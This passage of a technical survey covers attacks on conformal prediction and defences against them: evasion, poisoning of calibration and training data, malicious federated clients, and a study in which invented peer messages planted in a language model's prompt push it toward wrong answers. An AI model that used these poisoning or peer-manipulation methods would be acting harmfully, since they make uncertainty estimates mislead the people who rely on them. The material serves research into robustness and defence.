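Calibrating on attacked images requires the user to know the attack in advance, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* examines what happens when the user misjudges the attack's strength. For a fixed calibration attack, coverage falls as the test attack gets stronger. Calibrating with a stronger attack raises coverage. However, coverage stays within a few points of the target only for a limited range of test attack strengths, and an attacker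 who exceeds that range can still push it below the target.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, cut the average prediction set on attacked CIFAR-100 images from nearly 100 labels to 23.8. A refined training method called TRADES raised accuracy under attack from 28.5 to 32.1 percent but also increased the average set size to 27.6 labels. Set size also depends on where the true label ranks when the first guess is wrong, so a more accurate network does not always give smaller sets.

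The benefit of adversarial training was soon lost as the attack budget grew. On Caltech-256, which has 257 classes, adversarially trained networks gave prediction sets of 22 labels when the attack could change each colour value by 4 steps, 43 labels at 8 steps, 79 at 12 and 137 at 16. Coverage stayed between 89 and 93 percent throughout.

Liu and colleagues also tried an attack that spreads the network's probabilities as evenly as possible, which should enlarge the prediction sets. On CIFAR-100 the sets averaged 23.8 labels, the same as under the ordinary attack. But this test used adversarially trained networks and attacked the calibration data, so it is weak evidence about attacks that try to enlarge the sets when the threshold was computed from clean data.

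### Network intrusion detection

Intrusion detection is a more natural setting for evasion than classifying photographs, since people who send malicious traffic want it to go unnoticed. Li fine-tuned language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to sort records of network connections into five categories, such as normal traffic or a type of attack. In the threat model, the attacker can change features the sender controls, including packet counts, byte counts and durations. After each change, Li's procedure recalculates totals and rates to keep the record consistent, although this does not prove that real traffic could produce it.

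In the first experiment, Li altered the controllable features at random, by up to 0.15 on a normalised scale, without searching for harmful changes. The experiment used 300 calibration and 300 test records, with a 95 percent coverage target. The table gives the results for the model LLaMA3-8B on three public data sets, averaged over three runs.

| Data | True label ranked first after the change | Coverage, clean threshold | Coverage, reweighted | Coverage, matched calibration |
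|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 92.3% | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 32.1% | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 14.8% | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% |

The reweighted column shows coverage after applying the correction for known distribution shifts, with a likelihood ratio estimated from the data. The correction improved coverage on two data sets but never brought it up to the target. On RT-IoT2022 with a budget of 0.30, coverage ranged from 16 to 73 percent across runs. Li attributes this to a lack of overlap between altered and clean traffic, which puts nearly all the weight on a few calibration records.

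Matched calibration, which applies the same kind of random change to the calibration records, restored coverage on all three data sets. On HIKARI-2021, the prediction sets still held little more than one label. On CIC-IDS-2018, they averaged 4.2 of the 5 labels because the model often ranked the true label near the bottom, and changing the threshold doesn't change the ranking.

Li then tested a stronger attacker, who tries 20 random changes on the target model and keeps the one that most lowers the true label's probability. This attacker does not need to know the model's parameters or the threshold. Matched calibration accounts for random changes but not for the worst of 20, and on CIC-IDS-2018 its coverage fell to about 87 percent for LLaMA3-8B and to between 76 and 79 percent for Qwen3-8B.

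Coverage fell furthest when Li used this attack on RT-IoT2022 with clean calibration. Three language models had classified more than 99 percent of clean records correctly, with coverage near the target. Under attack, coverage fell to between 0 and 0.6 percent. The prediction sets still averaged less than one label, so their size gave little sign that the models were failing.

Li also retrained the models on only those features that the attacker could not change, either directly or through a recalculated total. None of 180 attack attempts altered these models' inputs, so G was zero and coverage did not change. This retraining lowered accuracy on clean traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points. When only the features under the attacker's direct control were removed, and the totals and rates that depend on them were kept, attacks still reduced coverage by 0.5 to 1 point. The protection depends on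 the attacker being unable to change the remaining features, and an attacker who also controls the machine at the other end of the connection could change them.

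## What can an attacker do by corrupting the calibration data?

An evasion attack must alter each test input separately. The threshold applies to all inputs, so an attacker who moves it once by corrupting the calibration data changes the prediction sets of every later user, even if their inputs are unaltered. The calibration data may not be hard to access, because many organisations buy labels from strangers on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024) mention as a source of unreliable labels in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*.

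### Bad models and bad thresholds

An attacker who poisons the training data can ruin the model, but this normally makes the prediction sets larger without lowering coverage, because the coverage theorem holds for bad models too.

*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) describes an exception, in which an attacker who knows the calibration examples can poison the training data so that the model does better on those examples than on new cases. The scores are then no longer exchangeable, and the threshold is too low, just as it is when a user calibrates on training examples.

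Poisoning the calibration set attacks the threshold directly, so coverage can fall even if the model is excellent. Zargarbashi and colleagues define the threat model as follows.

1. Chance draws n calibration examples and a test case, all exchangeable.
2. The attacker alters at most k of the n calibration examples. Depending on the version, the attacker can change their features, within the ball B(x), or their labels.
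3. The user computes the threshold from the altered set, without knowing which examples have changed.
4. The test case arrives unaltered.

The attacker here wants to lower coverage. Scholten and Günnemann also let the attacker insert and delete examples, and consider an attacker who wants to enlarge the prediction sets.

### How far k examples can move the threshold

The attacker can do the most damage if they can give the k altered examples any score. In the running example with n = 99 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose the attacker moves the k highest scores to the bottom of the list. The 90th smallest score in the new list is then the (90 − k)-th smallest in the old one. A clean test case scores at or below that value with probability (90 − k)/100. Coverage therefore falls by k/(n+1), so altering ten examples lowers it from 90 to 80 percent.

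An attacker can enlarge the prediction sets by replacing low calibration scores with very high ones. If ten of the 99 scores become infinite, the threshold, which is the 90th smallest score, is also infinite, so every prediction set contains every label. If the score is bounded, such as one minus the label's probability, raising those ten scores to the maximum of 1 has the same effect.

The harm from both attacks depends on the share of calibration examples altered, so altering ten examples out of 1,000 does much less harm than altering ten out of 99. Altering a share of about α lets one attack double the error rate and the other make the prediction sets useless. Users who want fewer errors choose a smaller α, which makes them easier to attack. With a 99 percent coverage target and 999 calibration examples, ten alterations are again enough to put every label in every set.

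Users would soon notice sets that contain every label. Lowering the threshold is harder to spot, because it only makes the sets smaller.

An attacker can choose scores freely in federated conformal prediction, where several clients, such as hospitals, keep their data private and send only scores or summaries of those scores to a central server. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) describes malicious clients that report scores of zero to cause undercoverage, or the maximum score to make prediction intervals too wide to use. Confusingly, it calls the first an "efficiency attack" and the second a "coverage attack".

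An attacker who cannot choose which honest examples to replace does much less harm by lowering the threshold. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) studies this case for regression, where the prediction set is an interval. In Huber contamination, a standard model in robust statistics, each calibration example comes with probability δ from a distribution the attacker picks. Zhang and colleagues show that, in a large sample, the lowest threshold the attacker can produce gives coverage of (1 − α − δ)/(1 − δ), and the highest gives (1 − α)/(1 − δ). The second expression reaches 100 percent at δ = α, where the attacker can make the intervals arbitrarily long.

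The table applies both kinds of attack to the running example.

| Scores altered, of 99 | Coverage, threshold lowered, attacker picks the examples | Coverage, threshold lowered, chance picks them | Coverage, threshold raised, attacker picks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 89% | 89.9% | 91% |
| 5 | 85% | 89.5% | 95% |
| 10 | 80% | 88.9% | 100%, every label |
| 20 | 70% | 87.5% | 100%, every label |

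When the examples are chosen at random, about nine in ten of the replaced scores were already below the threshold, so lowering them changes little. A targeted attacker replaces only scores near or above the threshold.

Barber and colleagues proposed a simple correction that works under Huber contamination. A user who knows δ can run conformal prediction with α(1 − δ) in place of α and get the full 1 − α coverage on clean cases. Zhang and colleagues prove that no weaker correction works for every distribution, even with unlimited data. But the correction does not fully protect against a targeted attacker. For δ = 0.05, it only changes α from 0.1 to 0.095, which moves the threshold in the running example from the 90th smallest score to the 91st. A targeted attacker with five alterations would still bring coverage down to 86 percent.

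### Changing labels or pixels

Most attackers can change calibration scores only indirectly, by altering a label or an image and accepting whatever score the model then produces.

Changing labels is nearly as powerful as choosing scores. Suppose the model gives a calibration photograph of a fox squirrel a probability of 0.05 for "fox squirrel" and 0.90 for "grey squirrel". The true label has a score of 0.95. If the attacker relabels the photograph "grey squirrel", its score drops to 0.10. The most damaging wrong labels are the ones that agree with the model's mistakes, so a user who checks for poisoned labels by looking for disagreements with the model would miss them. To raise the threshold instead, the attacker gives absurd labels to easy photographs.

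Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the first of these attacks on CIFAR-10 with calibration sets of 100 to 150 images. Coverage was 89.7 percent with clean labels, 87.2 percent after the worst single label change and 85.9 percent after the worst two. By the derivation above, each change should lower coverage by at most about one percentage point in a set of this size, so some of the drop may come from details of the experiment, such as rounding in the threshold's position.

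Small changes to the features are less effective, because the perturbation budget limits how far each score can move. An attacker who wants to lower the threshold alters the pixels of calibration images so that the model becomes more confident in the true label. In the same study, coverage fell only slightly when the attacker could alter a few images, and substantially when the attacker could alter all of them.

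An attacker may also target particular examples rather than the average. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Conformal Prediction* (2024) introduces attacks that manipulate the reported uncertainty of specific examples without access to the model's internals.

### Random mistakes usually make the sets larger

Wrong labels are common even without an attack, and they usually raise coverage. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about 50 people. They took the majority vote as the truth and calibrated on the labels of a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority on about 5 percent of images. With a 90 percent target, coverage of the majority label was about 93 percent.

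The model usually assigns a low probability to a randomly chosen label, so that label gets a high score and raises the threshold. If every wrong label scored above the threshold, a 5 percent error rate would give coverage of 0.90/0.95, or 94.7 percent, the most that Huber contamination can achieve at δ = 0.05. Einbinder and colleagues measured about 94 percent in a simulation with ten classes and 5 percent of labels changed at random. Random errors therefore enlarge the prediction sets almost as much as the worst contamination at that rate, but they don't reduce coverage.

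Einbinder and colleagues prove that coverage stays at or above the target when labels change uniformly at random, the score is APS, and the model ranks the classes in the right order. They prove a similar result for numerical outcomes with symmetric noise, under mild conditions.

Other kinds of noise lower coverage. In the simulation, coverage fell below the target when the noise changed labels from the rarest class to the most common one. Einbinder and colleagues note that this can happen in medicine, where annotators may mark a rare abnormal case as normal. In regression, coverage fell when the noise pulled outcomes towards their average, which makes the data look more predictable than they are. Einbinder and colleagues also prove that any noise that changes the labels reduces coverage for some score function.

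Sesia and colleagues give a formula for how far mislabelled calibration data move coverage from its target. For the label "cat", the formula uses the share of true cats whose "cat" score is at most the threshold, and the same share among inputs that the calibration data label "cat", rightly or wrongly. The first share minus the second, averaged over calibration sets, is the amount by which coverage for cats exceeds the target, up to a small finite-sample term. If the difference is negative, coverage falls below the target. Dogs mislabelled as cats typically have high "cat" scores, which makes the difference positive. An attacker who wants to lower coverage would instead mislabel dogs that the model already takes for cats, because their low "cat" scores can make the difference negative.

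A user who knows how the random mistakes arise can recover some of the lost precision. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) corrupted 20 percent of the calibration labels in a classification task built on Californian survey data. Ordinary APS had 93.1 percent coverage with 1.54 labels per set, while a method that used knowledge of the noise had 90.7 percent coverage with 1.47. For numerical outcomes, *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) found that a correction based on the right noise level brought intervals close to the length they would have with clean data. Underestimating the noise left the intervals somewhat too long, and overestimating it made them too short.

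These corrections lower the threshold to remove the excess coverage. If the wrong labels came from an attacker who had already lowered the threshold, the corrections would lower it further and reduce coverage even more.

### Searching for the most conservative threshold

Zargarbashi and colleagues defend against poisoning by using the highest threshold that any possible clean calibration set would produce. If the attacker changed at most k examples, the possible clean sets are those that differ from the poisoned set in at most k examples. The actual clean set is one of them, so its threshold cannot be higher than the one the method uses, and coverage on clean test cases is at least 1 − α.

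When the attacker can choose scores freely, the search reduces to taking the (90 + k)-th smallest score in the running example, where k is the number of corrupted scores the user wants to guard against. If an attacker has moved five high scores to the bottom, the 95th smallest score in the poisoned list is the old 90th. If nobody has attacked, using k = 5 gives the user 95 percent coverage and larger sets than necessary. For k = 10, the position is past the end of the list, so the sets contain every label.

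A defender who knows what the attacker can do can keep the threshold lower. If the attacker can only change labels, each example has a short list of possible scores, one per label. Zargarbashi and colleagues write the search over these scores as an integer program, an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, which standard software solved in a few minutes. For altered features, they use bounds on how far each score could have moved within the ball.

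In their CIFAR-10 test, the conservative threshold held coverage at 90.0 percent after one worst-case label change and 90.1 percent after two. The average set on clean data grew from 1.41 labels to 1.58 and 1.62, respectively. With protection against altered features at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, the sets averaged 1.76 labels if the attacker could alter three images, and 7.32 of the 10 possible labels if the attacker could alter them all.

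Zargarbashi and colleagues designed this defence to protect coverage, and they acknowledge that an attacker may want larger sets instead. The defence makes that attack easier. In the running example, a user who guards against five alterations uses the 95th smallest score, so an attacker needs only five infinite scores, rather than ten, to put every label in every set.

### Splitting the calibration data and voting

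Scholten and Günnemann limit how much any single example can affect the result. They tested their method with 1,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10 and a 90 percent coverage target.

1. A fixed rule based on the sum of an image's pixel values assigns each calibration image to one of 22 groups.
2. Each group produces its own threshold, so each test image gets 22 prediction sets.
3. The final set contains the labels that appear in at least 18 of the 22 sets.

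The required number of votes comes from the binomial distribution. If each of 22 independent sets contains the true label with probability 0.9, at least 18 of them contain it about 94 percent of the time, and at least 19 contain it about 83 percent of the time.

Changing a label, or inserting or deleting an image, affects one group and so at most one vote. Altering an image counts as one deletion and one insertion. Scholten and Günnemann could certify that more than 93 percent of the final sets would keep all their labels after four such changes, and that more than 87 percent would gain no new ones after 15. Removing a label is easier than adding one because it takes only a few lost votes. Even a label with all 22 votes is safe from four changes but not from five, while a label with two votes needs 16 more to enter the set.

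On clean data, the final sets had 90.2 percent coverage and contained 0.94 labels on average, so at least 6 percent of them must have been empty. An empty set keeps all its labels only because it has none.

The certificate protects individual prediction sets but gives only a weak guarantee of coverage. If up to 7 percent of the sets can lose a label, coverage on these images could fall from 90.2 percent to about 83 percent. By the derivation above, changing four labels in an undivided calibration set of 1,000 would lower coverage by at most 0.4 percentage points. The certificate's bound is so loose because it counts a whole group as lost once the attacker has altered one example in it.

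The proof that voting preserves coverage on clean data also has a gap, because it treats the 22 votes as independent. They all concern the same test case, and a hard case tends to lose many votes at once. If each group had only nine examples, each of the 22 sets would cover 90 percent of cases, but the vote would cover about 84 percent. The shortfall is smaller with larger groups, whose thresholds agree more closely, and no shortfall appears in the measured coverage of 90.2 percent.

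The same idea can protect against poisoned training data, but with greater drawbacks. Scholten and Günnemann trained 100 classifiers on separate parts of the training set and used their votes as the score. The prediction sets averaged 3.18 labels, and the researchers could certify only about a third of them against losing any labels when four training examples were poisoned. According to Zhang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since proposed EnCP, which also partitions the data and uses votes to defend against a limited number of poisoned training or calibration examples.

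### Who sets the limit on corruption?

Both defences assume the user knows a limit on how many examples the attacker has corrupted. The conservative search needs k as an input, and the voting certificate covers only a stated number of changes. The user cannot infer the number of corrupted examples from the data, since a calibration set with a few lowered scores looks like one from a slightly better model.

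If the limit is too low, coverage under the conservative threshold falls gradually. In the running example, a user who allows for five alterations but faces ten gets 85 percent coverage instead of 90.

In *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024) estimate the number of malicious clients when the user does not know it. They prove that their method's coverage approaches the target as the amount of data grows.

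Otherwise the user has to base the limit on who had access to the data. Suppose 20 people each labelled 50 of 1,000 calibration images, and the user believes that at most one of them is dishonest. Then k is 50, and the safe threshold for arbitrary scores is the 951st smallest score instead of the 901st. This higher threshold gives about 95 percent coverage if everyone was honest. To guard against two dishonest labellers in this way, the user would have to include every label in every prediction set.

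## What does an attacker gain by knowing how the conformal predictor works?

Some of the attacks described so far need little inside knowledge. Li's attacker knew neither the model's parameters nor the threshold, but still brought coverage close to zero on one data set by trying 20 random changes on each network record. More knowledge lets an attacker aim better with less effort. Keeping the threshold secret protects users less than they might expect.

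### What there is to know

| The attacker knows | What this adds |
|---|---|
| The model | Shows which change to an input raises the true label's score fastest |
| The score function | Lets the attacker aim at the number that decides which labels enter the set |
| The miscoverage level α | Lets an attacker with the model, the score and some labelled data estimate the threshold |
| The threshold q | Shows how far each score has to rise, and which covered cases are closest to dropping out |
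| The calibration examples | Give q exactly, together with the model, the score and α |
| The reported prediction sets | Show whether an attack worked, and which inputs the model finds hard |

Access to the model helps most with evasion. Without it, an attacker can still practise on a similar model, or try many changes and watch the results. Knowing the score function helps when the score is unusual, such as one averaged over many copies of the input with random noise added. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* reports that an attack designed for averaged scores does more damage to such predictors than ordinary PGD.

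Knowing the threshold q helps the attacker choose targets. Suppose q is 0.70 and the attacker can raise any true label's score by 0.10. The attack then works only on covered cases whose true label already scores above 0.60. If these make up 8 percent of all cases, an attacker who picks cases at random succeeds 8 percent of the time, while one who knows both q and the true labels' scores can succeed every time.

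### Why a secret threshold is weak protection

An attacker can often estimate the threshold q. Someone who has the model, the score function, α and 1,000 labelled examples from the same population can repeat the calibration and get a similar threshold. Anyone who can compute scores can also narrow down q from the reported sets, because each set contains exactly the labels that score at most q. If one set includes a label with a score of 0.68 and another omits a label with a score of 0.71, q is between 0.68 and 0.71.

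Many attackers don't need to know the threshold q. To push the true label out of the prediction set, the best altered input is the one that gives this label the highest score, and that input is the same for every value of q. If that score stays below q, no allowed change would have worked. Knowing q only lets the attacker stop early, with a less noticeable change, or skip inputs where the attack can't succeed.

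Hiding q might seem more useful against an attacker who wants to enlarge the prediction sets, since q determines how many wrong labels get in. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, Bao, Dang and colleagues get around this with an attack called OPSA, short for "optimal size attack". If a prediction set contains the true label, it must also contain every label with an equal or lower score, whatever q is. OPSA therefore tries to make as many wrong labels as possible fit better than the true one. It maximises

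M = Σ σ((f_k − f_y)/T),

where f_k is the network's raw output for label k, f_y is its output for the true label, and the sum runs over all labels. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so a wrong label far above the true one adds almost 1 to the sum and a label far below it adds almost nothing. T controls how sharp this transition is. The attack starts from a random change within the perturbation budget and improves it in small steps, much as PGD does. It needs the network's gradients and the true label, but not α or q.

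Bao and colleagues tested OPSA on CIFAR-10 against a network trained with TRADES, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. The average prediction set grew from 1.51 labels on clean images to 4.02. PGD raised the average almost as much, to 3.97. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks for testing accuracy, raised it only to 2.66, probably because making the top prediction wrong doesn't require raising the scores of other wrong labels. Against a network trained on OPSA's attacks, PGD produced slightly larger sets than OPSA.

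These experiments attacked the calibration images as well as the test images, so the threshold q rose with the attack and coverage stayed near 90 percent. They therefore do not measure how large the sets would become if q were secret and computed from clean data. But OPSA never uses q, so hiding it would not prevent the attack.

### An attack through false peers

An attacker can also do a lot of damage without access to the model's parameters and without changing the question. Yibo Hu and Hanyu Su show this in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (September 2026), where the attacker plants messages that a language model reads before it answers. This is possible in systems where several models share messages.

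1. Four open models answered multiple-choice questions alone. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.
2. Hu and Su used one minus an option's probability as its score, and computed the threshold from these solo answers with a 90 percent coverage target.
3. The models saw the questions again, this time followed by six short messages from invented peers. In one condition, all six gave the same wrong answer.
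4. Hu and Su checked whether the correct answer was still in the prediction set at the old threshold.

Coverage was 90.0 percent when the models answered alone and 73.9 percent when all the peers gave the same wrong answer. Giving one peer a title such as "lab supervisor" made little difference. When the peers disagreed, or all gave the correct answer, coverage rose to about 94 percent. These figures are averages over 2,000 random splits into calibration and test halves, and the experiment was run three times with different peer messages.

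The fall was larger in a broader test with six models and seven types of task, where coverage dropped to 69.8 percent. With a stricter target of 95 percent, coverage fell only to 86.4 percent. It did not fall with a 99 percent target, but the prediction sets then excluded almost nothing.

Peer pressure can move a correct answer in either direction across the threshold, so

loss of coverage = share of items pushed out − share of items pulled in.

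An item here is one question put to one model. In the first run, the wrong peers pushed the correct answer out of the set for 19.8 percent of all items and pulled it in for 3.2 percent. The difference, 16.6 percentage points, equals the fall in coverage from 90.1 to 73.5 percent. Wrong peers can pull the correct answer in when the model had been confident in a different wrong answer, because they draw probability away from that answer and some of it can go to the correct one.

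### Which covered answers drop out first

Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities and calibrated the average as a single predictor. Wrong peers lowered its coverage from 90.1 to 75.7 percent. The table divides the questions by the probability this predictor assigned to the correct answer before it saw any peers. The threshold falls near the boundary between the first and second rows.

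| Probability of the correct answer, alone | Coverage alone | Coverage with wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% of questions | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| Next 10% | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| Next 20% | 100% | 70.7% |
| Next 30% | 100% | 84.3% |
| Highest 30% | 100% | 97.3% |

Coverage fell most, from 87 to 47 percent, for correct answers that had barely made it into the set. An attacker who knows the threshold and the correct answers can find these cases. An attacker who knew the answers but not the threshold might instead target the lowest tenth, where the model looks weakest, which would raise coverage there from 13 to 24 percent.

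The figures for this group are uncertain. The first run had 1,200 items, or 300 questions for each of four models, so each tenth contains only about 30 questions. The 47 percent figure had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across the random splits.

Attackers can find vulnerable questions without the answer key. Hu and Su simulated three attackers who each chose 10 percent of the questions to attack. The first asked the system each question without peers and chose those it reported the least confidence in. Coverage on these questions fell from 92.2 to 51.9 percent. The second saw only the prediction sets and chose the questions with the largest ones, where coverage fell by 37.9 percentage points. The third never used the system and ranked the questions with a separate language model. Coverage on its chosen questions fell by 36.4 points. Attacking a random 10 percent lowered coverage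 by 14.3 points.

Attacking the least confident answers did as much damage as attacking the group just inside the threshold, so hiding the threshold would not have helped here. Overall coverage fell only from 90.1 to 86.0 percent, as the mixed-traffic formula predicts when most questions are unaffected. A system that refers questions to a human only when the set holds several answers may also stop doing so, because peer pressure can leave only the attacker's answer in the set.

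The three attackers chose their questions without the answer key, but their invented peers always gave a wrong answer, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. Someone who picked one of four options at random would name the correct one a quarter of the time. If the three wrong options worked as well as those in the experiment, coverage on the least confident questions would still fall by at least 28 percentage points.

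### Differences between models

The models differed widely in how far they followed their peers. The last column of the table gives each model's coverage when Hu and Su calibrated it separately.

| Model | Items where it switched to the peers' answer | Average fall in the correct answer's probability | Coverage with wrong peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 0.15 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | 0.23 | 74% |
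| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 0.38 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 0.75 | 61% |

Gemma and Qwen were about equally confident when they answered alone, so confidence did not predict which would keep its coverage. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, was the most confident before it saw any peers, but its coverage fell to 63 percent. Gemma's coverage of correct answers that had been just inside the set fell from 87 to 71 percent, a loss that its overall figure does not show.

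Calibration can also make a model look safer than it is. When all four models shared one threshold, Llama kept 99 percent coverage under pressure. That threshold was very loose for Llama because the other three models often gave the correct answer almost no probability. When Llama had its own threshold, its coverage fell to 72 percent.

Hu and Su suggest testing models with false peers before deployment and comparing how often they switch answers. This measure ranked six models' coverage under pressure fairly well, while accuracy and confidence without peers did not. But six models are too few to establish a safe rate of switching, and Hu and Su don't propose one.

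Hu and Su tested open models from 2024 with at most 32 billion parameters, so their experiments do not show how far today's strongest models would follow false peers. They wrote the peer messages into the prompt themselves rather than breaking into a working multi-agent system. They always used six peers and left the effect of fewer wrong peers to future work.

### Calibrating on attacked data

A natural defense against all these attacks is to calibrate on attacked data, as Liu and colleagues did. The examples then remain exchangeable if the calibration and test cases all carry the same kind of attack. Bao and colleagues point out that this also holds if each case receives the attack at random with the same probability.

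Qian and Xing work out the cost of a mismatch between the calibration attack and the test attack in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Suppose the calibration attack has strength a and the test attack has strength b. A small test attack lowers the true label's probability by about bs, where s is the network's sensitivity near the threshold. Calibrating on attacked data lowers the probability a label needs to enter the set by about as. In a simplified version of their result,

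coverage ≈ 1 − α − gs(b − a),

where g measures how densely the true labels' probabilities are packed around the threshold. (The formula in their preprint is twice as steep, apparently because of a slip in the algebra.) Coverage is on target when b = a.

A user who accepts coverage within β of the target can therefore tolerate test attacks with strengths from a − β/(gs) to a + β/(gs). Calibrating with a stronger attack moves this range up but doesn't widen it.

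Qian and Xing tested this on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. Their attack takes a single large step in the most harmful direction. The table shows coverage for a 90 percent target when the calibration attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack strength in training | Coverage, test attack 2 | Coverage, test attack 8 | Coverage, test attack 14 | Labels per set at 8 |
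|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 8.0 |
| 4 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.4 |
| 12 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1 |
| 16 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.5 |

Without adversarial training, coverage behaved as the theory predicts. It fell by about 0.65 percentage points for each extra step of test attack, and stayed between 88 and 92 percent for test attacks of 4 to 10 steps. Calibrating on a 16-step attack moved that range to 13 to 18 steps but did not widen it. In both cases the prediction sets held at least 8 of the 10 possible labels, so they were of little use even when coverage was on target.

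After training on strong attacks, the effect reversed. A test attack much weaker than the calibration attack lowered coverage to 71 or 67 percent. A user therefore can't calibrate with the strongest attack they can imagine and assume weaker ones are harmless. The networks may have learned to recognise the one-step attack they trained on, which would make a stronger version easier to classify. If so, the small sets in the last two rows are weak evidence about attackers who use many small steps.

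Recalibration worked in the peer study too, but it again made the sets larger. Hu and Su calibrated the averaged predictor on answers given under pressure, and its coverage returned to 90.0 percent. For the correct answers that had been just inside the set, coverage rose from 47.4 to 83.9 percent. The new threshold admitted any option with a probability of at least 0.009, down from 0.103. The average set under pressure grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the 4 options.

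Hu and Su argue that this repair requires the user to know which questions the attacker will target, and a user who knew that could remove the false messages instead. A user could also apply the looser threshold to every question. This would produce larger sets and cover clean questions more often than necessary, but it would protect against the kind of peer pressure in the calibration data. More persuasive messages could still lower coverage.

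### Why reweighting fails against an attacker who adapts

Another option is to keep the clean calibration data and weight it by the likelihood ratio, as a user can for a known distribution shift.

In the peer study, the attack changes the model's scores for the answers but not the distribution of questions. The ratio is therefore 1 for every question, and the weighted threshold equals the ordinary one. As Hu and Su point out, even a user who knew which questions the attacker would choose could not fix this by weighting questions.

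The user could treat the peer messages as part of the input, but would first have to collect calibration examples that contain them, since solo calibration data do not. Suppose half of the new examples have confident messages and half have polite ones, and the attacker currently sends only confident ones. The right weights are then 2 for confident messages and 0 for polite ones. If 90 percent of correct answers under confident messages score at most 0.80, the threshold is about 0.80. If the attacker then switches to polite messages, and only 60 percent of correct answers under those score at most 0.80, coverage falls to 60 percent.

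The user can estimate new weights, but the attacker can then change the mixture of messages again. For any fixed mixture covered by the calibration data, some set of weights gives the right coverage, but no single set works for every mixture. More data would not help, because the attacker chooses the test distribution after seeing what the user has done. The user would have to prepare for the worst mixture or keep adjusting the threshold as errors come in.

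### When the user can predict the response

People sometimes respond to a predictor in ways its user can model. A loan applicant may close a credit card to improve a credit score, and a spammer may reword an email. Both want a particular result, and changing their data has some drawback for them. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) uses these goals and drawbacks to choose a threshold.

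1. The user lists the possible responses, from no change at all to the most effort anyone is likely to make. Each response is a rule that turns an original input into an altered one.
2. For every calibration example, the user applies each response in turn and records the highest score that the true label reaches.
3. The user computes the threshold from these highest scores in the usual way.

The ordinary rank argument applies because the user treats every example the same way. If the original examples are exchangeable, so are their highest scores. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − α, the prediction set contains the true label under every response on the list.

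Csillag and colleagues suggest several ways to make the list. The user can assume that people maximise their benefit minus the cost of changing their data, or simulate people who try small random changes and keep the best one. More rounds of changes simulate more effort.

The guarantee has four requirements. The original calibration and test examples must be exchangeable. The true label must stay the same when the input changes; for example, a student who makes their records look better must not become less likely to drop out by doing so. The list of responses must include the one people actually make. Finally, the responses may depend on the score function but not on the computed threshold q. Someone who sees q and reacts to it would violate this, although the user can avoid the problem by listing the best response to every possible threshold.

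Csillag and colleagues tested strategic conformal prediction with a 90 percent coverage target on emails where simulated spammers tried to exclude the label "spam". Ordinary conformal prediction had 15 percent coverage and the strategic version had 91 percent, but its sets were larger by 1.06 labels on average. Since there are only two labels, most of the sets probably contained both. With a model trained to anticipate the spammers, coverage was 90 percent and the sets grew by only 0.38 labels.

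The guarantee still holds if people make less effort than the user expects, but more effort can break it. Csillag and colleagues show that when the actual response is missing from the list, the loss of coverage is at most the average total variation distance between that response and the closest one listed. This bound helps only if the responses are partly random. If they are deterministic, even a tiny difference between the predicted and actual outputs gives a distance of 1, and the bound allows zero coverage.

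Some users can wait for the population to settle and then calibrate on its new behaviour. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies predictors that change the population they describe. A bank's lending rule, for example, affects who gets into debt and therefore who defaults. The bank retrains its model on the new data, which changes the population again, and so on. The paper measures the strength of this feedback by a number L. If two predictors differ by a distance d, the populations they produce differ by at most Ld in total variation.

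If L is below 1, each round of retraining can change less than the one before, and the process can settle. The user then calibrates on fresh data. Feedback magnifies small errors in the model, so the user needs roughly 1/(1−L)² times as much data as without feedback, or 4 times as much for L = 0.5 and 100 times for L = 0.9. Where this works, the sets only have to cover the behaviour that emerges, so they can be smaller than those of Csillag and colleagues.

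If L is 1 or more, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method can guarantee the target coverage for every such population and still exclude any labels. Their proof uses two populations that look almost the same under any given predictor. Feedback eventually drives one to a state where nearly every outcome is 1 and the other to a state where nearly every outcome is 0. The data are not enough to tell the two populations apart reliably, so the method has no reliable basis for choosing which outcome to leave out.

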